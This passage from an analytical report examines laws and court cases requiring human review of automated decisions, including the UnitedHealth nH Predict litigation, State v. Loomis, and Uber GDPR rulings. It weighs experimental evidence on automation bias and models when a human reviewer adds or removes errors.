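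The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed five of the families' seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two surviving claims, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, depend only on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise. This gives patients on privately run Medicare plans a way to sue that state insurance laws do not. But they could lose it if an insurer removed the promise from next year's policies. The phrase "clinical services staff" is also vague, and UnitedHealth might argue that it includes an employee who is not a doctor.

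The "90% error rate" claimed for nH Predict is based only on denials that patients appealed. The complaint alleges that more than 90% of those denials were reversed. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, explains that only about 0.2% of patients allegedly appealed. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody knows how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the overall error rate may be much lower than 90%, but 18 reversals out of 20 would still be a good reason to check the rest.

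Potter also cites internal documents in which the subsidiary behind the program set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the program's forecast. Staff who missed it risked discipline. For a patient with a forecast of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to an average across many patients, staff had more room to depart from individual forecasts but still had a reason not to. The target bears on whether reviewers had the power to refuse a forecast, and it could be better evidence than time logs, because a reviewer may read every page and still follow the forecast to protect her job.

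The families will be able to test this because a magistrate judge largely granted their request for documents on 9 March 2026, in an *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). UnitedHealth must hand over performance reviews and pay data for the care coordinators and medical directors who worked on these claims, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The company must also identify the people involved in denying care to 300 potential class members, and produce some records from as early as 2017, two years before it began using the program.

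The older records allow a comparison with the period before the program. A Senate subcommittee found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the company began using it. The company could have tightened its criteria at the same time, so the increase doesn't prove that doctors stopped reading files. But if pay and performance targets changed too, the families would have a plausible explanation for why reviewers stopped disagreeing with the program.

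The judge refused access to the program's source code, underlying data and embedded medical guidelines (Chipman and Graham, 2026, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*). That limit seems sensible in this case because the families need to show who made the decisions, and staff records are more useful for that than code.

By September 2026, the court had made no finding on the quality of UnitedHealth's reviews. On 1 September it allowed the company to add a defence and gave the families until 14 October to name their experts (Elkins's *Scheduling Order* (2026)). UnitedHealth Group filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) three days later. Humana also faces a suit over the same program, in which a *Scheduling Order* (2026) set a 15 October deadline for the plaintiffs' expert reports on class certification.

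### A judge and a risk score

In *State v. Loomis*, the reviewer was a judge. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that rated him a high risk for reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, partly because the company kept its method secret and he could not challenge how the program had weighed his answers.

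The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016 but limited how judges may use COMPAS risk scores. A score may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether the offender can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must explain what other factors independently support the sentence. Reports containing the scores must carry written warnings, including that the scores rest on group data and that studies have questioned whether they rate minority offenders as too risky.

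The requirement for independent reasons resembles paragraph 3 of the bridge clause, which makes the reviewer consult a record that the software did not produce. But the requirement is weaker in that a judge who has already seen "high risk" can usually find something in a criminal record to support a long sentence, and may sincerely believe that the score made no difference. Loomis's judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and an appeal court has almost no way to test such a statement.

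The warnings have a similar weakness, because they advise caution without specifying how much a judge should discount a particular score. They would be more useful if they gave the program's error rate for people with a comparable record, which a judge could weigh against the other evidence.

### Who has to prove it, and what they can win

| Setting | Who has to prove what | What the affected person may get |
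|---|---|---|
| GDPR claim in court | The company must substantiate the human review it relies on | An explanation, a reopened decision or damages |
| GDPR investigation | The company must be able to demonstrate compliance | Often nothing directly, since a fine goes to the state |
| Cigna's employer health plans | The patient must prove that Cigna used PxDx and broke the plan | An order changing the process |
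| UnitedHealth's Medicare policies | The members must prove breach of contract | Damages |
| Sentencing in Wisconsin | The defendant must prove improper reliance by clear and convincing evidence | A new sentencing |
| Dismissal under California's SB 947 | The employer must prove compliance once automated use is shown | Damages, if an official brings the case |
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | The company must rebut a presumption that the output mattered | A review, but no right to sue for one |

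The burden is heaviest for Loomis, who had the least access to the program and faced the most serious consequence. Courts impose it because they presume that judges act properly and do not want to reopen every sentence. But that presumption is more reasonable about a judge's honesty than about his ability to notice how a score affected him. It would be fairer to require the prosecution to show that the evidence other than the score supports the sentence, which would rarely be difficult in a strong case.

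The GDPR arrangement works better. Uber knew who its reviewers were and what they did, and its drivers could not have obtained that evidence on their own. It was therefore reasonable for Uber to lose when it could not explain the reviewers' work.

The April 2023 rulings entitled the drivers to information, but Uber did not provide enough of it. That October an Amsterdam court ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, a statement from the drivers' union ADCU. A full year at that daily rate would cost €1.46 million, which a company of Uber's size might pay to keep its fraud detection secret. Uber had also relied on trade secrecy in the appeal, but the court rejected that argument (Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023)).

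Reopening a decision can help a driver more than a large fine against the company. In a separate case in April 2021, an Amsterdam court annulled several dismissals and ordered Uber to reinstate the drivers, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). But Uber had not appeared to defend itself, so the court did not test its account of human review.

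In the American case against Cigna, the judge dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. If the remaining federal claim succeeds, Cigna could have to change how it reviews everyone's bills, which would help future patients more than the two who sued.

In the UnitedHealth case, the families argue that members overpaid for insurance that did not include the promised review. UnitedHealth has responded with the filed-rate defence, under which courts generally do not second-guess prices that a regulator has approved. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) opposes that defence. If the overpayment theory succeeds, it could compensate members who were never refused care. It would help Gene Lokken's family less, because they paid for nearly a year of his care themselves and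 a partial refund of his premiums would cover little of that.

### xAI's lawsuit against Colorado

Some American rules may not last long enough for a court to interpret them. In xAI's lawsuit over Colorado's original AI act, the state's attorney general joined the company in asking the court to suspend enforcement while the case continued. The resulting order also covers the law that replaced the act. Davis Wright Tremaine reported in May 2026 that xAI had signalled it would seek a new injunction and had until 11 June to do so.

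The new law still takes effect in January unless the court blocks it, but the 14-day margin in the order means the suspension does more than briefly delay enforcement. If the court ruled on 1 February, the attorney general could never take action against a lender that ignored a request for review on 10 January, even if xAI lost.

The lawsuit may also be harder to win now that Colorado has dropped the duties that attracted much of the criticism. A duty to have a human reconsider a refused loan application is a less obvious target than a duty to prevent discrimination by an AI model.

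### The executive order and Congress

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list those it considered onerous. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. In the order, he criticised Colorado's original act by name. Lowenstein Sandler (2026) said in May that the order complicated the position for businesses. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so a company that stopped offering reviews because of the order would still be breaking any state law that required them.

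The funding threat could work without a court victory, because a legislature that expects to lose broadband grants may weaken a bill before passing it, and nobody could challenge that decision in court.

Congress could override state laws directly, but it had not done so by early December 2026. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99–1 that July to remove that provision from the bill. Republican leaders then tried to add an override to the annual defence bill, but dropped it after opposition from both parties. Bills that this Congress does not pass before its term ends in January 2027 will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce them.

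An override would affect some review duties more than others. The House's ten-year ban exempted laws that treat AI like other systems doing similar work. Missouri's 1997 rule on insurance refusals and the engineer's duty of responsible charge would probably have survived, because both apply whether or not anyone used AI. Colorado's law and SB 947 would have been much more vulnerable. The executive order also called for draft federal legislation that would leave states free to regulate their own purchase and use of AI, which would protect Montana's rule.

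The bridge clause is even safer, because American courts often treat a state agency as a customer instead of a regulator when it sets terms for work it is paying for. A federal ban on state regulation may then not apply. Congress could write a ban that covers public contracts, but it would have to do so clearly.

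## What a meaningful review requires and whether reviewers catch errors

A court can establish whether a reviewer opened the file, spent more than 1.2 seconds on it and had the power to refuse, but only experiments can show whether such a reviewer is likely to catch a mistake. The laws are written on the assumption that a reviewer is likely to do so if she is competent and independent, has authority, information and enough time, and does not simply defer to the software. Colorado's five conditions for reviewers and California's three for human involvement cover most of that list. Each condition is in effect a prediction about how people behave, and researchers have tested several of them.

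Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to have an AI agent write six short computer programs and to hand in each one when they were satisfied with it. Two of the six contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 defects for which the researchers had results.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the compulsory check, but in 23 cases the extra work was generic, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code. One program ignored refunds that it was supposed to subtract from a customer's bill. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five cases, participants ran a test that exposed the defect but misread the result.

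Participants also rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 failures. A reviewer's signed statement that she is satisfied with a recommendation is therefore weak evidence that it is correct.

### Competence, training and time

Knowledge of the subject helped in that experiment. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

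Experience also helps radiologists catch errors, but even the most experienced miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the rating was wrong, the most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, and the least experienced readers' from 80% to 20%. The researchers made 12 of the last 40 ratings wrong, which is probably far more than a hospital would tolerate.

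Training in AI did not stop flawed advice from lowering physicians' scores in a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73%, against 85% for the others. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat. There is better evidence that subject knowledge helps reviewers, but Montana's law does not require reviewers to have it.

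It is unclear whether more time helps reviewers catch errors. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent 10.8 minutes on programs whose defect they fixed and 5.8 minutes on the others, but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 assessments of tissue samples with AI advice. In about 7% of these assessments, an expert gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. Time pressure did not change that share, but it made the resulting errors larger. More time might therefore make reviewers' mistakes less serious but no less frequent.

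### Information that the software chose

A reviewer needs material to compare the recommendation with, and it matters who selected that material. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians on questions about skin conditions. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw the answer from an AI system called CORA and the sources it cited. They judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

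CORA raised the physicians' accuracy from 71% to 83%. In 48 cases, the physician had been right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where none of the sources seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. The difference is very large, although the numbers are small.

A physician who reads the cited sources would appear to satisfy a duty to consider "other relevant information", but in this experiment those sources misled her. This is a reason to require the comparison record to come from somewhere other than those sources, as paragraph 3 of the bridge clause does.

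The evidence for duties to explain an output is mixed. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments and found that explanations made no significant difference. Their *AutoAnalysis* (2026), however, covers 420 newer papers on generative AI and links explanations to better performance than people achieve alone. That link may reflect other features of the experiments that used explanations, so it is too early to treat an explanation as a safeguard.

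### Authority and pressure

American bail judges have full authority to override an algorithm's recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied how judges used that authority. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have done, and most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. Reviewers need the power to override, but who the reviewers are seems to matter more.

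A recommendation can also change how much blame a judge risks by disagreeing with it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. One plausible reason is that a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice has an excuse if the person commits another crime.

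*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and returned to normal soon after the vote. Misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed, so the judges agreed with the algorithm more often without using it any better.

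These findings give some support to Colorado's draft rule that senior managers must not steer a review. The support is indirect, because none of the studies compared protected reviewers with unprotected ones.

### Reviewers who defer too little

A ban on simply deferring to software is based on the assumption that reviewers follow it too readily. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this assumption on 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked each professional to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and paid them according to how a chosen applicant had performed.

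Some participants chose alone. Others had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that strongly favoured men and also favoured Germans. The researchers told those with advice which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both AIs equally, but not very much. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following the AI every time. The generic AI still influenced them. Professionals who chose alone slightly favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men.

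The professionals therefore ignored a lot of useful advice without correcting its bias. In the Commission's summary, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The setting was artificial, since the "job" was adding up numbers and the professionals saw only six facts about each applicant. But their request for better guidance on when to override an AI is a fair criticism of the statutes, which mostly require reviewers not to defer to the AI and give no further guidance.

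People don't always defer to AI in real work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a hospital trial, found no detectable difference between the clinical notes of physicians who had help from a chatbot and the notes of those who did not. The physicians were evidently not copying the chatbot's text, but this doesn't show that they would have noticed its mistakes.

### When review adds mistakes

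Reviewers can reject good recommendations as well as bad ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines effective oversight by whether it reduces harm, and includes the risks that human intervention introduces. Three numbers are enough to work out the effect on the number of errors:

- *e* is the share of the AI's recommendations that are wrong.
- *d* is the share of those wrong recommendations that the reviewer catches and corrects.
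- *f* is the share of correct recommendations that she wrongly overrides.

The share of wrong decisions after review is then *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Suppose the bridge contractor's software makes 10,000 recommendations and 5% are wrong. The reviewer catches 40% of the errors and wrongly overrides 3% of the good recommendations. She corrects 200 of the 500 errors, leaving 300, but adds 285 by overriding some of the 9,500 good recommendations, so the total rises to 585 errors.

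Suppose a share *e* of the AI's recommendations are wrong, and reviewers correct a share *d* of those but wrongly change a share *f* of the correct ones. Review then removes a share *ed* of errors and adds (1 − *e*)*f*, so it reduces the total number of errors only if *d* is greater than *f*(1 − *e*)/*e*. With *e* at 5% and *f* at 3%, reviewers must correct more than 57% of the wrong recommendations. The table changes one number at a time.

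| | Errors before review | Caught | Good recommendations spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 500 | 200 | 285 | 585 |
| Reviewer catches 60% | 500 | 300 | 285 | 485 |
| Reviewer wrongly overrides 1% | 500 | 200 | 95 | 395 |
| Software is wrong 1% of the time | 100 | 40 | 297 | 357 |

Reducing wrongful overrides helps more here than catching an extra 100 errors, yet the statutes contain little about wrongful overrides. The last row is the hardest case for supporters of review. When the software is better, adding the same reviewer more than triples the number of errors. Even a reviewer who caught every software error would leave 297 errors, all from wrongful overrides.

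Chanda and colleagues' published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions. The physicians ended up right in 31 of those 92 (*d* = 34%) and wrong in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA had been right (*f* = 10%). At that *f*, *d* would have had to exceed 73% for their review to reduce errors. The physicians made 215 errors alone and 128 with CORA's help, but CORA alone would have made 92. However, they were answering exam questions and had no patient to examine.

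Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. If missing one of the software's errors does ten times as much harm as wrongly changing a correct recommendation, review reduces the total harm in the first example from 5,000 units to 3,285. Review breaks even when a missed error does about 1.4 times as much harm as a wrongly changed recommendation. This supports the insurance laws that send only refusals to a clinician, since a wrongful refusal can do far more harm than a wrongful approval.

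But if wrongly reopening a gas valve after an earthquake is ten times as harmful as wrongly leaving it closed, the same reviewer increases the harm from 500 units to 3,150.

An average detection rate does not show whether a reviewer catches the most serious errors. Suppose ten of the 500 errors would remove the bridge's temporary supports too early, at a cost of $1 million each, and every other mistake, including a wrongful override, costs $1,000. One reviewer catches 200 minor errors and none of the dangerous ones, and makes 285 wrongful overrides. The total cost rises slightly, from $10.49 million to about $10.58 million. Another reviewer catches five of the dangerous errors and nothing else, with the same number of wrongful overrides. Her detection rate is only 1%, but the cost falls to about $5.78 million. A separate check for temporary supports, as in paragraph 7 of the bridge clause,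 is a better use of a reviewer's time than equal attention to everything.

### Remedies on trial

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested the idea that reviewers are harder to sway if they write down their own answer before seeing the software's. The trial involved 70 clinicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to detect a gap of less than about ten points. The clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

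The clinicians' answers also influenced the AI's. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician answered first, and 3% of the time when the AI answered first. A reviewer who decides first should therefore not show the software her answer. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also all answered first, yet they abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted. Deciding first is more certain to be useful as evidence, because a court can see from the written answer what the reviewer thought before the software could influence her.

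**Planted errors.** An agency could plant known mistakes in the reviewer's work and withdraw any she approves before anyone acts on them. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through, and the share of defects participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain part of the rise, since every participant got the feedback. Vigilance also seems to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a program with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second group had only six people, so the exact rate is uncertain.

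An employer can use planted errors to measure *d*, even if they don't keep reviewers alert, but can't measure it from an override rate. If a reviewer catches 20 of 50 planted errors, she catches roughly 40% of mistakes like those. To estimate *f*, someone else has to recheck a sample of her overrides.

A cap on caseload would rule out reviews too fast for anyone to read the file. Beyond the time needed for that, the pathology results suggest that extra time may limit the size of errors more than their number, and a programmer given five more minutes could use them to rerun the same useless example. A cap is more likely to work if it comes with an instruction about what to check.

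The effect of adding a second reviewer depends on how the two opinions are combined. The figures here assume two reviewers like the one in the first example, whose mistakes are independent. If either can override the software, they catch 64% of its errors but spoil 561 good recommendations, and the total number of mistakes rises to 741. If both must agree to override it, they catch only 16% of its errors but spoil only about nine good recommendations, and the total falls to 429. Letting either reviewer override the software may still be better for dangerous errors, because far fewer of them are missed.

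The second opinion could come from other software. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other AI models, and a note about ChatGPT's usual accuracy. That group scored 7.6 points higher, though the true gain could be as small as 1.4 points. The trial can't separate the light's effect from the note's. The light would also fail if all the models made the same mistake.

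Checking a random 400 of the 10,000 recommendations would find only about 20 of the 500 errors, but it would give an estimate of the software's error rate: 5%, give or take two percentage points. If the developer then halved that rate, there would be 250 fewer errors, a larger reduction than the reviewer achieved by checking every recommendation, and no reviewer would have changed a correct recommendation to a wrong one.

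### Theatre, responsibility and a hearing

Critics go further and call the human in the loop "procedural theater", a phrase Khan quotes in her survey of American bills. Green made the fullest version of this charge in 2022, arguing that people cannot do what oversight policies require of them and that the policies therefore make flawed algorithms look safe. He also argued that the policies shift blame from the officials who chose the system to the employees who operate it.

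Khan gives the example of a Black man whom Detroit police arrested because of a facial-recognition match that was clearly wrong. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. But the investigators had not chosen the system, and the chief had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time. Khan calls this a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for a situation in which a worker absorbs the responsibility for a system's failure.

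The later experiments support much of Green's case, but he was somewhat too pessimistic about people. One bail judge in ten improved on the algorithm, and physicians resisted CORA very well when its sources looked weak. His argument about frequent overrides is harder to rebut. An agency that trusts a tool only because it expects staff to override it often should improve the tool or stop using it.

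Defenders of human review reply that it has purposes other than catching errors. *Better together*, an article on oversight under the EU AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as part of fairness. If a platform suspends a user's account, she may want a person to hear her explanation and answer for the decision, even if that person is no more accurate than the software.

This is a good reply, but it defends some laws better than others, because a hearing requires the reviewer to hear from the affected person. The EU's platform workers can discuss the facts with a contact person, and a surgeon in California can telephone the clinician who refused an operation. A reviewer who confirms a welder's dismissal from the gate log gives him no such opportunity. On this argument, review on request has an advantage over prior review, because the affected person takes part.

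Holding a reviewer responsible is also fair only if the reviewer had the time and power to act differently. A California bill, AB 2575, proposed to protect healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. This protection would stop a hospital from using a nurse as a scapegoat. But if it covered a nurse who had every chance to notice the mistake, it would remove some of the accountability that supporters of human review value.

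Green proposed making the institution answer for the system. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it publicly, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get the public's approval. An agency could produce that evidence by planting errors and counting how many its reviewers catch. If they caught 10%, the agency could still keep them to hear complaints, but it could no longer present them as quality control.

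### When the AI is more accurate or faster than the reviewer

Meta-analyses help to show when a human reviewer improves decisions. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis, people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The result depended on which one was better. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%. There, people had the final say despite being less accurate, and they were not good at judging when to overrule the AI.

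The 2026 follow-up found the same pattern with generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by about a third of a standard deviation. Results varied widely between experiments, and only a small share had tested the AI alone.

Better design can narrow the gap between clinicians using AI and the AI alone. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring, but their system compared the clinician's reasoning with its own and pointed out disagreements. Their clinicians scored 82–85%, which was not significantly below the AI's own 87% but did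 not improve on it.

If the software's decisions are more accurate than the reviewer's, asking her to decide again will mostly add errors. She is more useful if she checks for information the software could not have. The site manager may have seen that the crane is broken, and the welder's foreman may know that the gate clock runs fast. Neither has to be better than the software at planning work or spotting lateness. Vaccaro and colleagues' latest results fit this approach, since people and AI did better together when they divided the work. A law could require the reviewer to confirm the inputs and speak to the person affected, and allow her to override the software only for a reason she can state.

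It is hard to keep reviewers attentive. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) lists attention and motivation among the requirements for effective oversight, and warns that people may feel useless when a very accurate system leaves them little to contribute. In an experiment cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), recruiters with better AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with deliberately imperfect AI. The statutes mostly regulate what reviewers know and may do, and few address their motivation to stay attentive.

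Even a skilled reviewer cannot read 10,000 recommendations an hour. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that people approve the system before use, monitor it as it runs, and decide individual cases only above a certain value or where someone vulnerable is involved. For example, a public owner might let software settle payment changes below $5,000, review a sample of them each week, and send larger changes to a person.

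That seems a sensible use of limited attention, but very little of what happens is then reviewed. The official who sets the $5,000 limit influences every small payment without examining any of them. A Montana agency that adopted this arrangement would still break the state's rule whenever the software recommended a small change that could affect someone's rights and nobody looked at it.
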